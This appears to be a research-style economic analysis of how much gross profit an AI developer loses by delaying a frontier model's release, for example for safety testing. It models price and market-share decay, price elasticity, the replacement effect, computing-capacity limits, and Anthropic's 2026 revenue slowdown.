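Competition does affect flagship prices, but mainly through new releases. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2. OpenAI may have already planned that price, but it had a reason to match Anthropic's. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes professionals as quick to switch models over cost if the quality holds up.

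Some price cuts don't appear in these headline rates. Large customers negotiate discounts, and makers charge less for cached tokens, which are text the model has already processed and can reuse. Fable 5.1 had the same headline price as Fable 5, but Anthropic cut the price of reading a million cached tokens from $1 to $0.25. Ignoring the charge for storing text in the cache, a coding job that reads 10 million cached tokens and 1 million new ones and writes 200,000 would cost $30 on Fable 5 and $22.50 on Fable 5.1, a quarter less.

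### Better models and bigger jobs

Customers have used much of the savings from falling prices to buy better models. On OpenRouter, the average price customers paid in 2025 stayed around $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that, over the same year, the model behind the median token rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.44 on an intelligence index. A company that keeps releasing better models can therefore keep its average price steady. Its older models lose revenue because customers leave them, even if their prices never change.

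Closed models lead open-weight ones by even more in dollars than in tokens. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, at an average of six times the price of open-weight ones. If the average prices cover those same tokens, closed models took about 96% of the spending.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote more before answering. A new flagship that writes more can bring in more money per job than the old one at the same price per token, but its maker also has to pay for the extra computing, so gross profit may rise by much less.

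A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2. But on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether code is good enough to add to a real project, Opus 5.5 averaged $12.82 per task at its highest effort setting. Fable 5.2 achieved nearly the same score for $6.72 at a lower setting, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task.

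### Price, share and market growth

A model's weekly revenue is its price per token, multiplied by its share of all the tokens customers buy, multiplied by the size of the market in tokens:

R(t) = p(t) × s(t) × M(t)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weekly rates simply add up:

λ = λ_price + λ_share − g

Here λ is the decay rate of the model's revenue, λ_price is the rate at which the average price customers pay for the model falls, λ_share is the rate at which it loses market share, and g is the market's growth rate.

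Suppose a model's price falls 1% a week through discounts, its market share falls 4% a week, and the market grows 5% a week. The model's revenue decay rate is 1% + 4% − 5% = 0.

| Week | Price per million tokens | Share of tokens | Market (trillion tokens a week) | Weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 10.0% | 100 | $100 million |
| 4 | $9.61 | 8.5% | 122 | $100 million |
| 8 | $9.23 | 7.3% | 149 | $100 million |
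| 12 | $8.87 | 6.2% | 182 | $100 million |

The model has lost more than a third of its share, but its revenue hasn't changed. Growth of 5% a week is about 13-fold a year, which is very fast but close to the growth of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. If market growth slowed to 2% a week, the model's revenue would fall by 3% a week, with a half-life of 23 weeks, even if customers left no faster than before.

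Growth also makes a delay more expensive. If market growth had kept the new model's advantage in the first section's example at $30 million a week, the four-week delay would have cost $120 million instead of $111 million.

This formula can easily count the same loss twice. Ramp's data, for example, give a model's share of spending, which already reflects its price. A calculation that uses share of spending should therefore leave out λ_price and measure the market in dollars.

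A subtler mistake is to use the fall in the fixed-performance price as λ_price. If a model's own price stays the same while rivals offer equal quality for less, the model loses revenue through lost share. Adding a 4.4% weekly price fall to a 5% weekly loss of share would give a decay rate of 9.4% per week and a half-life of about 7 weeks. If the model's price never changed, the correct half-life is about 14 weeks, before accounting for market growth. For most flagships, λ_price is probably close to zero between releases, apart from discounts.

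### When a price cut raises revenue

The terms in the formula also affect one another, because a lower price attracts customers. Price elasticity is the percentage by which sales volume rises when the price falls by 1%. (Economists usually write it with a minus sign.) If the elasticity ε is constant, revenue is proportional to p^(1−ε), where p is the price. When ε is above one, a price cut raises revenue because the extra sales more than make up for the lower price. A price cut reduces revenue when ε is below one and leaves it unchanged when ε is exactly one.

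Gross profit is harder to maintain than revenue after a price cut, because the maker has to pay to serve the extra tokens. Suppose a model brings in $100 million a week and costs $50 million a week to serve. Its maker then cuts the price by 20%, as from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while the serving cost per token stays the same.

| Elasticity | Change in tokens sold | Revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
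| 0.5 | +12% | $89 million | $34 million |
| 1.0 | +25% | $100 million | $38 million |
| 1.1 | +28% | $102 million | $38 million |
| 2.5 | +75% | $140 million | $52 million |

With an elasticity of 1.1, revenue rises slightly but gross profit falls by almost a quarter. The cut raises gross profit only if the elasticity is above about 2.3. If the new version also costs 20% less to serve per token, gross profit rises or falls in line with revenue, so it increases when the elasticity is above one.

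The best available estimates of the elasticity are 1.08 and 1.11. Demirer and colleagues got them by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, which holds the model's quality constant. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter automatically sending many requests to cheaper hosts, rather than from customers. The method can't measure the elasticity for a closed flagship model, because its price is nearly the same wherever it is sold.

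Elasticity should be lower when all sellers cut prices at once, since none of them can win customers from the others. Demirer and colleagues expect market-wide elasticity to be well below their estimates, at least in the short run. Aubakirova and colleagues also describe overall demand as inelastic, with an elasticity below one, although customers found many more uses for some very cheap models. Over several years, lower prices may increase use much more as firms find new work for AI.

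If OpenAI had kept its flagship at $10 and $50 in November 2026, Anthropic's price cut might have brought in enough new customers to make up for the lower price. But OpenAI matched the cut, so both companies were selling at 20% less and neither had much of a price advantage. If the elasticity for a matched cut is 0.5, each would lose about 11% of its flagship revenue, before any growth in the market.

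## Turning a decay rate into a cost per week

Estimating the cost of a delay requires a starting profit as well as a decay rate. The starting profit, F, is the incremental gross profit the new model would earn each week if it were released on the planned date. The next section covers how to set F for a real company. This section uses the hypothetical company from the first section, whose current models earn $50 million a week in gross profit. The new model would add $30 million a week, so F is $30 million.

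The new model's advantage has a half-life of 16 weeks, so λ is 0.0433, or about 4.3% per week. This is toward the slow end of the 3% to 9% range suggested by how long real models stay ahead. The company plans to replace the model 20 weeks after the planned release date and is considering a six-week delay.

With these inputs, the delay could cost $86 million, $159 million or about $277 million, depending on whether the advantage starts to shrink on the planned release date or the actual one, and on whether later models are also delayed.

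### If the advantage shrinks with the calendar

Suppose rivals improve at the same speed whether or not the new model is on sale. Its advantage then shrinks from the planned release date onward, even while the company is still testing it. In week t after that date, the model is worth F·e^(−λt) a week. When the late model finally comes out, it earns what it would have been earning by then anyway, so the company loses only the profit from the weeks before the release. Adding up those w weeks gives the cost:

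C = F ∫₀ʷ e^(−λt) dt = F(1 − e^(−λw)) / λ

For a six-week delay, that is $159 million. (For the four-week delay in the first section, at 5% a week, the formula gives $109 million instead of $111 million, because it lets profit fall during each week and not just between weeks.)

The table shows how the result changes with the decay rate. The last column compares the cost with F/λ, the total the model would add if its advantage faded with no replacement.

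| Decay rate per week | Half-life | Cost of a one-week delay | Cost of a six-week delay | Share of lifetime value lost in one week / six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 weeks | $29.6 million | $165 million | 3% / 16% |
| 4.3% | 16 weeks | $29.4 million | $159 million | 4% / 23% |
| 5% | 14 weeks | $29.3 million | $156 million | 5% / 26% |
| 9% | 8 weeks | $28.7 million | $139 million | 9% / 42% |

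The first week of delay costs about F, whatever the decay rate λ is. Even for a six-week delay, tripling λ lowers the cost by only 16%, while any percentage error in F causes the same percentage error in the cost. A company considering a short delay therefore needs a good estimate of F much more than one of λ.

The share of the model's value lost to the delay depends heavily on the decay rate, and even more so once a successor replaces the model. If the successor arrives after 20 weeks, the model adds about $401 million in total instead of $692 million, so the same $159 million loss is about 40% of the total instead of about 23%.

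Software teams already use a rough version of this calculation. TechWell's *The Cost of Delay for Not Shipping on Time* (2014) recommends estimating lost sales by multiplying the weeks of delay by peak weekly sales. Here that gives 6 × $30 million = $180 million, which is too high because sales wouldn't have stayed at their peak for six weeks. For short delays, multiplying by 1 − λw/2 roughly corrects for this and gives $157 million.

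### If the decline starts at release

Some of the decline may not begin until the model is released, when some customers try it and are disappointed. Competitors also can't train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, until it is released.

If the whole decline starts at release, a late model still earns the full $30 million in its first week. The company loses money only if something shortens the time the model has to earn revenue, such as a successor that still arrives on schedule. Drug companies have this problem with patents. A delayed drug loses some of its patent-protected sales, and doctors start prescribing other drugs in the meantime, according to a Georgia Tech article on late product launches.

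If the successor is due T weeks after the planned release, the late model has only T − w weeks on sale. The delay removes the last w weeks of its decline:

C = F(e^(−λ(T−w)) − e^(−λT)) / λ

If T is 20 weeks and w is six, the cost is $86 million. This is the earlier $159 million multiplied by e^(−λ(T−w)), or 0.545, which is the fraction of the advantage that remains after 14 weeks on sale.

The two assumptions also move the cost of each additional week in opposite directions. If the advantage shrinks with calendar time, the first week of delay costs $29.4 million and the sixth costs $23.6 million, because the highest-earning weeks are lost first. If the decline starts at release, the first week costs $12.9 million and the sixth costs $16.0 million, because a longer delay removes earlier weeks, when the model earns more.

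The gap between the two estimates narrows when successors come quickly. Flagship models have lasted roughly 9 to 18 weeks on average, depending on the company. The six-week delay costs $94 million if a successor is due after 18 weeks. If the successor is due after nine weeks, the delay costs $139 million, because the model would have had few low-revenue weeks to lose.

A mixture of both kinds of decline is more realistic than either extreme. If half of the 4.3% weekly decline follows the calendar and half starts at release, the delay costs about $125 million, close to the midpoint between the costs at the two extremes.

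This estimate depends on the successor's release date staying fixed. *Optimal Product Launch Times in a Duopoly* (Savin and Terwiesch, 2005) describes two standard assumptions about late products. In some models the whole sales curve shifts later, and in others the market window closes on a set date. If the curve shifted, our company would collect all of its $692 million six weeks late and lose only the interest, about $8 million at 10% a year.

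Savin and Terwiesch think both assumptions are too simple because they leave out competitors and word of mouth. In their model, two products compete for a limited number of customers, and early buyers influence later ones. They find that a company whose competitor is running late may do better to speed up its own launch than to use the extra time. A rival's delay therefore doesn't necessarily make it cheaper for an AI company to delay its own release.

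They also found that a delay can be the most profitable choice even when a slightly later launch would reduce profit. Their model includes production costs that fall with more development time, which has no close equivalent when a company holds back a finished AI model. But judging a delay one week at a time can still be misleading when the cost of each week changes.

### If every later release slips too

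The two formulas so far assume that only one model is late. If the company needs that model to build the next one, or the same staff must finish testing it before starting on its successor, every later release may also slip by six weeks. The company then earns the profits it originally planned, but six weeks later.

Over a horizon of H weeks, the delayed company spends the first w weeks earning what it earns now. It then repeats the original path, but runs out of time before reaching the last w weeks of it. The cost is the difference between those two periods:

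C(H) = ∫_{H−w}^{H} G(t) dt − w·G(0) ≈ w[G(H) − G(0)]

G(0) is weekly gross profit just before the planned release, and G(H) is what it would be at the end of the horizon without the delay. Profit between those two dates does not affect the cost of the delay.

Suppose the company expects this model and its successors to double weekly gross profit from $50 million to $100 million within a year. The approximation gives a cost of 6 × $50 million = $300 million. If growth is smooth, the exact cost is about $277 million, because profit would average $96 million a week over the last six weeks of the year.

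The result depends heavily on the horizon. If profit doubles again in the second year, the same six-week slip costs about $850 million over two years, and the cost keeps rising for as long as the company grows. With twelvefold growth in a year, like Anthropic's recent revenue growth, the slip would cost our hypothetical company $2.8 billion in the first year alone. If profit ended the year where it began, the formula would give a cost of zero.

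The formula behind these figures assumes that all of the company's growth is delayed by six weeks. But some growth would continue during the delay, as customers found new uses for AI and some of them bought more of the company's existing models. The formula overstates the loss for that part of the growth. It can also understate the loss, because each late model would face stronger competitors than it would have if released on time.

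The company can also catch up, so a delay to one AI model doesn't have to delay the next by as much. That would limit the "compounding impact" that TechWell says a late project can have on other projects. In the example, each week the whole schedule slips costs about $50 million by the end of the year. If researchers can use the finished model while the safety team tests it, they might save most of the six weeks, and the cost would fall back toward $159 million or less.

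### Telling the cases apart

No published study of AI models seems to test these assumptions against one another. Some of the data for such a test exist, and the simplest approach is to plot the same models' revenue both by date and by weeks since release.

If a model's advantage shrinks with calendar time, models of different ages should lose revenue in the same weeks, especially when a rival releases something better. If the decline starts at release, their revenue curves should line up when plotted by time since release. This comparison should exclude customers who only upgraded to a newer model.

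The little evidence available is mixed. Fradkin finds that usage of a new model jumps at release and then settles within a few weeks, which suggests that usage depends partly on the time since that model's release. But Claude Opus 4.6 was still earning more than the newer Opus 4.7 in July 2026, which weakly suggests that age isn't the only factor.

A company could learn more about when the decline starts by comparing its own forecasts with sales after a late launch. If a model's advantage shrinks over time even before release, the late model in the example should launch at about $23 million a week, 23% below the original forecast of $30 million. If the decline starts at release, it should launch at $30 million. Forecasts of AI sales are probably too unreliable for a single launch to show which is right, but several late launches might.

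The company can tell whether later releases slip by comparing the next model's release date with the original plan. Outsiders rarely know the planned date, but they can look at the gap between releases. An unusually short gap after a late model suggests that the company caught up.

Share prices are another source of evidence, because investors should count losses from later products as well as the late one. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* looked at 101 companies that announced delays and found that their market value fell by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. But an announcement can also reveal that a product is in trouble or that its managers planned badly, so the fall may overstate the cost of the lost weeks.

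Without better evidence, calendar decay remains the most sensible central assumption for a frontier model. Decay from release gives a reasonable low estimate if the successor stays on schedule. An estimate that assumes a permanent slip in the schedule should come with a stated horizon and some reason to think the company can't catch up.

None of the three formulas covers customers who leave during the delay and never come back. If losing these customers cut the late model's profit by 10% for the rest of its 20 weeks, it would add about $24 million to the $159 million.

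### A model of rivals' progress

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) explains formally why an AI model loses value even when it hasn't changed. The paper treats the AI model's capability as an asset whose value depends on how it compares with the competition. Its economic model has no release dates, so it assumes calendar decay and can't be used to test that assumption.

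In their model, each customer picks one supplier by weighing capability against price, with some random variation in taste. A firm's market share is:

s_i = K_i^θ e^(−p_i) / Σ K_k^θ e^(−p_k)

K is capability, p is price, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5, so a firm with 10% more capability than an equally priced rival attracts 27% more customers.

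The annual rate at which a firm's capability loses value is then:

δ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × gap

Here δ₀ covers worn-out servers and software upkeep, g is the growth rate of the technological frontier, and the gap is how far the firm trails the leader. For N competing firms, δ₁ equals 1 + θ(1 − 1/N). With four firms, δ₁ is about 2.9, so a firm that makes no progress loses nearly 30% of its value in a year when the frontier grows 10%. With two firms, it would lose about 23%.

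The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is much less certain. Zhang and Zhang's simulation uses 1.5 for δ₁ instead of the 2.9 that their formula gives, so their numbers imply several rates of decline.

| Version | Annual rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, frontier growth only | 29% | 125 weeks |
| Formula, including the 8% for δ₀ | 37% | 98 weeks |
| Simulation, firm that stops innovating | 23% | 157 weeks |
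| Simulation, firms that fall behind a faster rival | over 40% | under 90 weeks |

The simulation's results also conflict with one another. Zhang and Zhang report that a firm that stops innovating loses market share at 23% a year, and that its share falls from 25% to almost nothing within three years. But at 23% a year, the firm would still have about 12.5% of the market after three years. Their demand equation gives a share of about 14% after three years if the firm's three rivals improve by 10% a year and prices stay equal.

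Some of the inputs are hard to defend too. Zhang and Zhang base the 10% growth rate partly on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year. They attribute the 8% for δ₀ to a five-year schedule for writing off chips, which would normally mean 20% a year. They say θ comes from comparing GPT-4 with Claude 3, but they show no data.

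A deeper problem with the growth rate is that capability has no natural unit. A 10% improvement could mean a slightly higher benchmark score or a large change in what customers can do. In the demand equation, how quickly a firm loses share depends only on the product θg, so choosing θ and g separately means little unless both use the same capability scale.

The half-lives are also far longer than the 8 to 23 weeks implied by decay rates of 3% to 9% a week. The formula gives a decline of 5% a week only if the frontier grows by about 90% a year instead of 10%. Zhang and Zhang checked their results by varying several parameters by up to 20% across 500 runs, which is a narrow range when the frontier's growth rate may be off by a factor of nine.

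Some of this difference is legitimate, because Zhang and Zhang measure what a little more capability is worth to the whole firm, while λ measures how fast one model loses its advantage over the alternatives. A firm can keep most of its customers even if that advantage disappears within months. Zhang and Zhang also assume that customers can switch suppliers at any moment, with no contracts or switching costs, which would make the predicted decline too fast rather than too slow.

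The model's structure is more useful than its numbers, and none of the 23% to 40% figures should go into an estimate of what a week of delay costs. The structure suggests that λ should be higher in markets with more competitors and with customers who care more about quality. The gap term also implies that a company behind the leader loses value faster, by an extra six percentage points a year for each 10% it trails.

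### The six-month rule

Long before frontier models, product developers had a rule that shipping six months late costs a third of a product's profit. Playbook's *Cost of Delay* traces the rule to Donald Reinertsen, a McKinsey consultant who wrote after his 1983 study that six months of delay "can reduce" a product's lifetime profit by 33%.

As the rule spread, its figure changed from a maximum loss to an average one. Milling (1990), in *Time - A Key Factor in Corporate Strategy*, cites a 1989 article by Dumaine and attributes to McKinsey the claim that a delay can cause a loss of up to 30%. *New Product Development*, a paper on the tradeoff between quality and speed, presents the figure as what companies lose "on average".

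The apparent confirmation in Playbook's example rests on assumed sales losses: 10% in the first year, 6% in the second and 2% in each later year. Under those assumptions, a one-month delay costs 5.5% of lifetime profit, and six times 5.5% is 33%. But Playbook warns that a six-month delay doesn't always cost six times as much as a one-month delay.

People usually cite the rule without the assumptions about growth and prices that produced it. A hypothetical product shows how those assumptions can turn a six-month delay into a loss of a third. The product sells for $100 at first, and competition cuts the price by 6% every half-year, or about 12% a year. Each unit costs $65 to make. The company sells 100,000 units in the first half-year and increases sales by 25% every half-year, until the price falls below the unit cost after three and a half years.

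If the product launches six months late, its sales build up in the same way from the later date, but prices keep falling on the original schedule.

| Half-year | Price | Profit if on time ($m) | Profit if six months late ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 2 | $94.00 | 3.63 | 2.90 |
| 3 | $88.36 | 3.65 | 2.92 |
| 4 | $83.06 | 3.53 | 2.82 |
| 5 | $78.07 | 3.19 | 2.55 |
| 6 | $73.39 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
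| 7 | $68.99 | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| Total | | 21.58 | 14.46 |

The late product earns 33% less because of the combined effect of a lost half-year, falling prices and growing sales. If prices and sales were steady, losing one of seven half-years would reduce profit by only 14%. Falling prices alone raise the loss to 27%, because the delay removes the half-year with the highest profit per unit. Sales growth alone raises it to 25%, because the late product is half a year behind and sells 20% fewer units in every remaining half-year.

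Other assumptions give very different results. Playbook summarizes four patterns from one of Reinertsen's later books, all of which assume that sales end on the original date. A monopolist loses least, because customers wait and then buy quickly. In a new market, sales build up at the usual speed but peak later. In a typical market, some customers go elsewhere and the peak is lower. Where switching is expensive, sales also build up more slowly, because customers who bought a rival's product tend to stay with it. An AI company with many metered customers is probably close to the typical pattern, while one selling long contracts may be closer to the last.

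The other half of the rule, about overspending on development, applies poorly to AI. According to *New Product Development*, the same McKinsey study found that overspending on development by 50% reduced profit by only 3.5%. That implies a development budget of about 7% of the product's profit. OpenAI spent billions on research and development in the months before GPT-5, so a 50% overrun would be a large expense.

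*Reaping benefit from speed to market* recommends calculating how much a week of delay affects profit instead of setting a general target for speed. For the hypothetical AI company, a six-month delay would miss the model's entire 20 weeks as the flagship. A delay of about five weeks would cost the company a third of the profit expected over those 20 weeks if the model's advantage shrinks whether or not it has been released. If the advantage starts to shrink only at release, it would take a delay of almost nine weeks to lose that much.

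## Working out what the new model would add

The starting profit, F, is easy to set too high because a successful new model takes much of its early revenue from the company's own older models.

### What customers keep paying

During a short delay, subscriptions and fixed contracts keep bringing in money, but contracts cover only a small part of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver. That is about eight weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. If Anthropic delivers it evenly over two years, these contracts guarantee about 8% of weekly revenue.

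The rest of the baseline depends largely on customers who mostly stay even though they could leave at any time, such as the businesses that were still paying for Claude Opus 4.6 in July 2026.

The baseline could depend heavily on a few very large customers. 许, in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. If a customer of that size moved its work to a rival during a delay, the baseline would drop far more than it would at an average rate of customer loss.

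The baseline also has a trend, which a company could best estimate from a period with no new releases. Anthropic had hardly any such periods in 2026 because it released models so often, so its sales figures always include the effect of a recent launch.

### Arrow's replacement effect

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. A monopolist that earned P before the invention and earns P′ afterward gains only P′ − P. An inventor with no old sales to lose can gain all of P′ if the invention is big enough. Economists later named this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces its old profit.

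Suppose the hypothetical company's new model would bring in $120 million a week, but $60 million of that would replace sales of its older models. At a gross margin of 50%, the new model would earn $60 million a week in gross profit, but the older models would earn $30 million less, so F is $30 million. A startup with the same $120 million in sales and no older products would gain the full $60 million.

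A new model's early sales can therefore reveal very little about F. Opus 5 went on sale on July 24, 2026, and accounted for 3.5% of July's model spending in the Ramp breakdown that Willison relayed. If businesses spent evenly through the month, its share in its first eight days was about 14%. Much of that spending presumably shifted from Opus 4.8.

Arrow also showed that the replacement effect is proportionally strongest for small improvements. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of each unit from $50 to $40. A monopolist's profit rises from $625 to $900, a gain of $275. In a competitive industry, the price is already $50 and customers buy 50 units, so the inventor can collect a $10 royalty on each, or $500. The monopolist therefore gains 55% as much as the inventor. That share would be about 51% if the invention saved only $1 a unit,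 and 70% if it saved $40. For an AI company, this suggests that a minor update mostly moves existing customers to the new model, and that delaying it costs little.

AI companies aren't monopolists in Arrow's sense, because he counted a temporary monopoly as closer to competition if new firms could still enter with their own innovations. That describes the market for frontier models fairly well. When a company holds back a model, rivals may still take some of the profit from its older models. The amount to subtract is therefore what the older models would earn with those rivals on the market, and the lower that amount is, the higher F is.

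The effect can also reverse when the invention is a new product instead of a cheaper process. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that a monopolist can gain more from adding a better product than a separate firm would gain by launching it against the monopolist. The monopolist loses some old sales, but it can set the two prices together, while in the paper's model the separate firm competes against the old product. Anthropic can set the prices of Fable and Opus together, so F isn't necessarily small just because a company already sells a close substitute.

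### Adjustments to F

The hypothetical company's $30 million a week could break down as follows.

| Change after release | Revenue ($m a week) | Serving cost ($m a week) | Gross profit ($m a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customers | +25 | +12.5 | +12.5 |
| More work from existing customers | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| Higher prices for existing work | +15 | 0 | +15 |
| Higher cost of serving existing work | 0 | +7.5 | −7.5 |
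| Total | +60 | +30 | +30 |

**New customers** raise F by an amount that varies a lot between releases. Willison relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% in under two months in the summer of 2026, to over $40 billion, after the launch of GPT-5.6. The increase is worth about $200 million a week, which is best treated as an upper limit on what GPT-5.6 added. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, and OpenAI also cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by up to 80% in late July, as 许 notes. The Financial Times called OpenAI's start to the year sluggish, even though OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the spring.

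**Customers who stay** because of the new model also raise F, because the baseline would have fallen without the release. A company can account for these customers by lowering the baseline or by adding their profit to the new model's, but doing both counts them twice.

**Higher prices** raise F the most per dollar of revenue, because they add no serving cost. But new versions have often lowered prices. According to Kharazian, the average price per million tokens on Ramp fell 21% in the month to October 2026, while spending rose 1.65%. This implies that businesses bought about 29% more tokens for almost the same money. The sellers' gross profit therefore fell, unless the cost of serving each token fell about as fast as the price.

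**Serving costs** can raise or lower F, and the public figures for Anthropic conflict. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens, which would mean a gross margin of about 85%, and $9.7 billion on research computing, for a total of $12.1 billion. But *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) cites figures from the amended prospectus that imply only about $8.9 billion for all computing and infrastructure in those six months. The margin range of 30% to 50% still seems safer, though an 85% margin would roughly double F.

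**Postponed purchases** reduce the cost of a delay. If the hypothetical company recovers a fifth of the delayed profit after release, its six-week delay costs $127 million instead of $159 million. The share it recovers depends on what customers use the model for. A firm can put off rewriting an old program until a better model arrives, but a customer-service chatbot has to answer questions as they come in. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. The share of spending that can wait may therefore be shrinking.

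**Customers who leave for good** make a delay more expensive, because the loss continues after the model comes out. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering large customers discounts in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. If a rival signs up a customer on similar terms during a delay, the developer may lose that customer's business for years.

### When computing runs short

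These adjustments assume that the company has enough computers to serve the extra demand. If its computers are already fully used, a better model can't add much volume, but it can still add profit if customers will pay more for the work those computers do.

The hypothetical company currently spends $50 million a week on computing. To meet all customer demand for the new model, it would need to spend $30 million more at normal prices.

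| Situation | Revenue ($m a week) | Computing cost ($m a week) | F ($m a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra machines at the normal price | 160 | 80 | 30 |
| No extra machines, same revenue per machine | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| No extra machines, 20% more revenue per machine | 120 | 50 | 20 |
| Extra machines at 1.5 times the normal price | 160 | 95 | 15 |
| Extra machines at twice the normal price | 160 | 110 | 0 |

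A more efficient model can also raise revenue. If each job needs 40% less computing, the same machines can do two-thirds more jobs. But if the company also charges 40% less per job, the extra jobs only offset the lower price, and revenue stays the same.

Anthropic seems to have been renting extra computing capacity at a high price. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term capacity was about half of its third-quarter computing bill. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic buys this capacity when demand is high and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated facilities open.

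Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The average for the whole quarter was 58 cents. Some of the extra computing went to research, so 80 cents overstates the cost of serving more customers. Still, the average margin probably overstates F while Anthropic depends on expensive rented machines.

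A short delay may not let the company return those machines. Bloomberg has reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, but neither company's filing confirms that the payment was for the short-term computing. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that run into early 2027. During a six-week delay, Anthropic would save money only by using the machines for something else.

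### Using the model before release

One such use is research, which the company's own staff can do with the model before customers can buy it. F leaves out the value of this work, since nobody pays for internal use.

Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach a threshold at which, according to 吕, one year would bring as much progress as two years at the 2018–2024 pace. The company has not found that any existing model meets this threshold. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without such gains.

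Even if the researchers can't use the new model, they still have the old one. If research runs at speed s_old with the old model and s_new with the new one, keeping the new model from researchers for w weeks sets back the next release by about:

slip = w(1 − s_old / s_new)

Suppose research goes 1.6 times as fast with the old model as without AI, and would go 2 times as fast with the new one. The old model then gives 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 of the new model's research speed, so a six-week delay loses 6 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.2 weeks of progress. The next release would slip by all six weeks only if research stopped completely. It would slip by more than 1.2 weeks if staff spent the delay on safety tests instead of research. Outsiders can't observe how much either model speeds up research.

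### Anthropic's slow third quarter

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of how revenue responds when rivals have better models. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, mostly because the starting revenue was much higher. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Had it added $6.8 billion again, growth would still have fallen to 59%. The shortfall from the second quarter's increase was about $1.4 billion, or 8% of third-quarter revenue.

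Growth seems to have slowed more sharply in the monthly figures. Annualized revenue grew about 18% a month from May to July, from $47 billion to $65 billion. SaaStr calculates that it grew only 3% to 4% a month in August and September. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, also sees very little growth after July, and he finds it telling that Anthropic gave investors no annualized figure for September. Both calculations treat $65 billion as the pace for the whole of July. If it was the pace at the end of the month, growth in August and September works out at about 10% a month.

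Anthropic lost $600 million to cheaper new versions and contractual discounts, which is about 40% of the $1.4 billion shortfall. Kharazian considers falling prices the main cause of the slowdown, according to SaaStr. But pressure from rivals may be why Anthropic cut its prices.

Better rival models could plausibly explain Anthropic's slowdown, but their effect is hard to separate from that of price. GPT-5.6 came out in July, just before Anthropic's growth slowed, and *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Ramp's data soon showed OpenAI winning back American businesses. In September, the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points, while Anthropic's rose by 0.25. But OpenAI had also just made some of its models much cheaper. Mowshowitz's other example, GPT-6 Astra, arrived only in September, too late to explain a weak August.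 Anthropic still took 60.5% of the token spending on Ramp in late October.

Anthropic's rules on customer data may have put some businesses off Fable. From June 9, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organizations that had agreements to store nothing, according to Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reported that Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for this reason. The rule was a safety measure, so any sales lost because of it were a cost of safety that did not come from delaying a release.

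The timing fits. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* covered a planned alternative on September 2, but *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported only in late November that business customers could keep the data on their own servers. The size of the effect is less clear, because customers who avoided Fable could use Opus 5 at half the price. If half of any extra Fable revenue had replaced Opus revenue, adding $600 million would have required Fable's share of Anthropic's sales to rise from about 11% to 18%. That seems possible, but it is a large increase to attribute to a data policy when Fable was also expensive.

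Export controls and other government restrictions look like a weaker explanation. The US government limited Fable 5's rollout in June, when Anthropic was still growing very fast, though the limits could have hurt the third quarter if customers who had to wait chose something else. It is also unclear how much revenue Anthropic lost by enforcing its own rules. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Removing many of them over the summer could explain the whole shortfall, but the prospectus doesn't split the figure by quarter.

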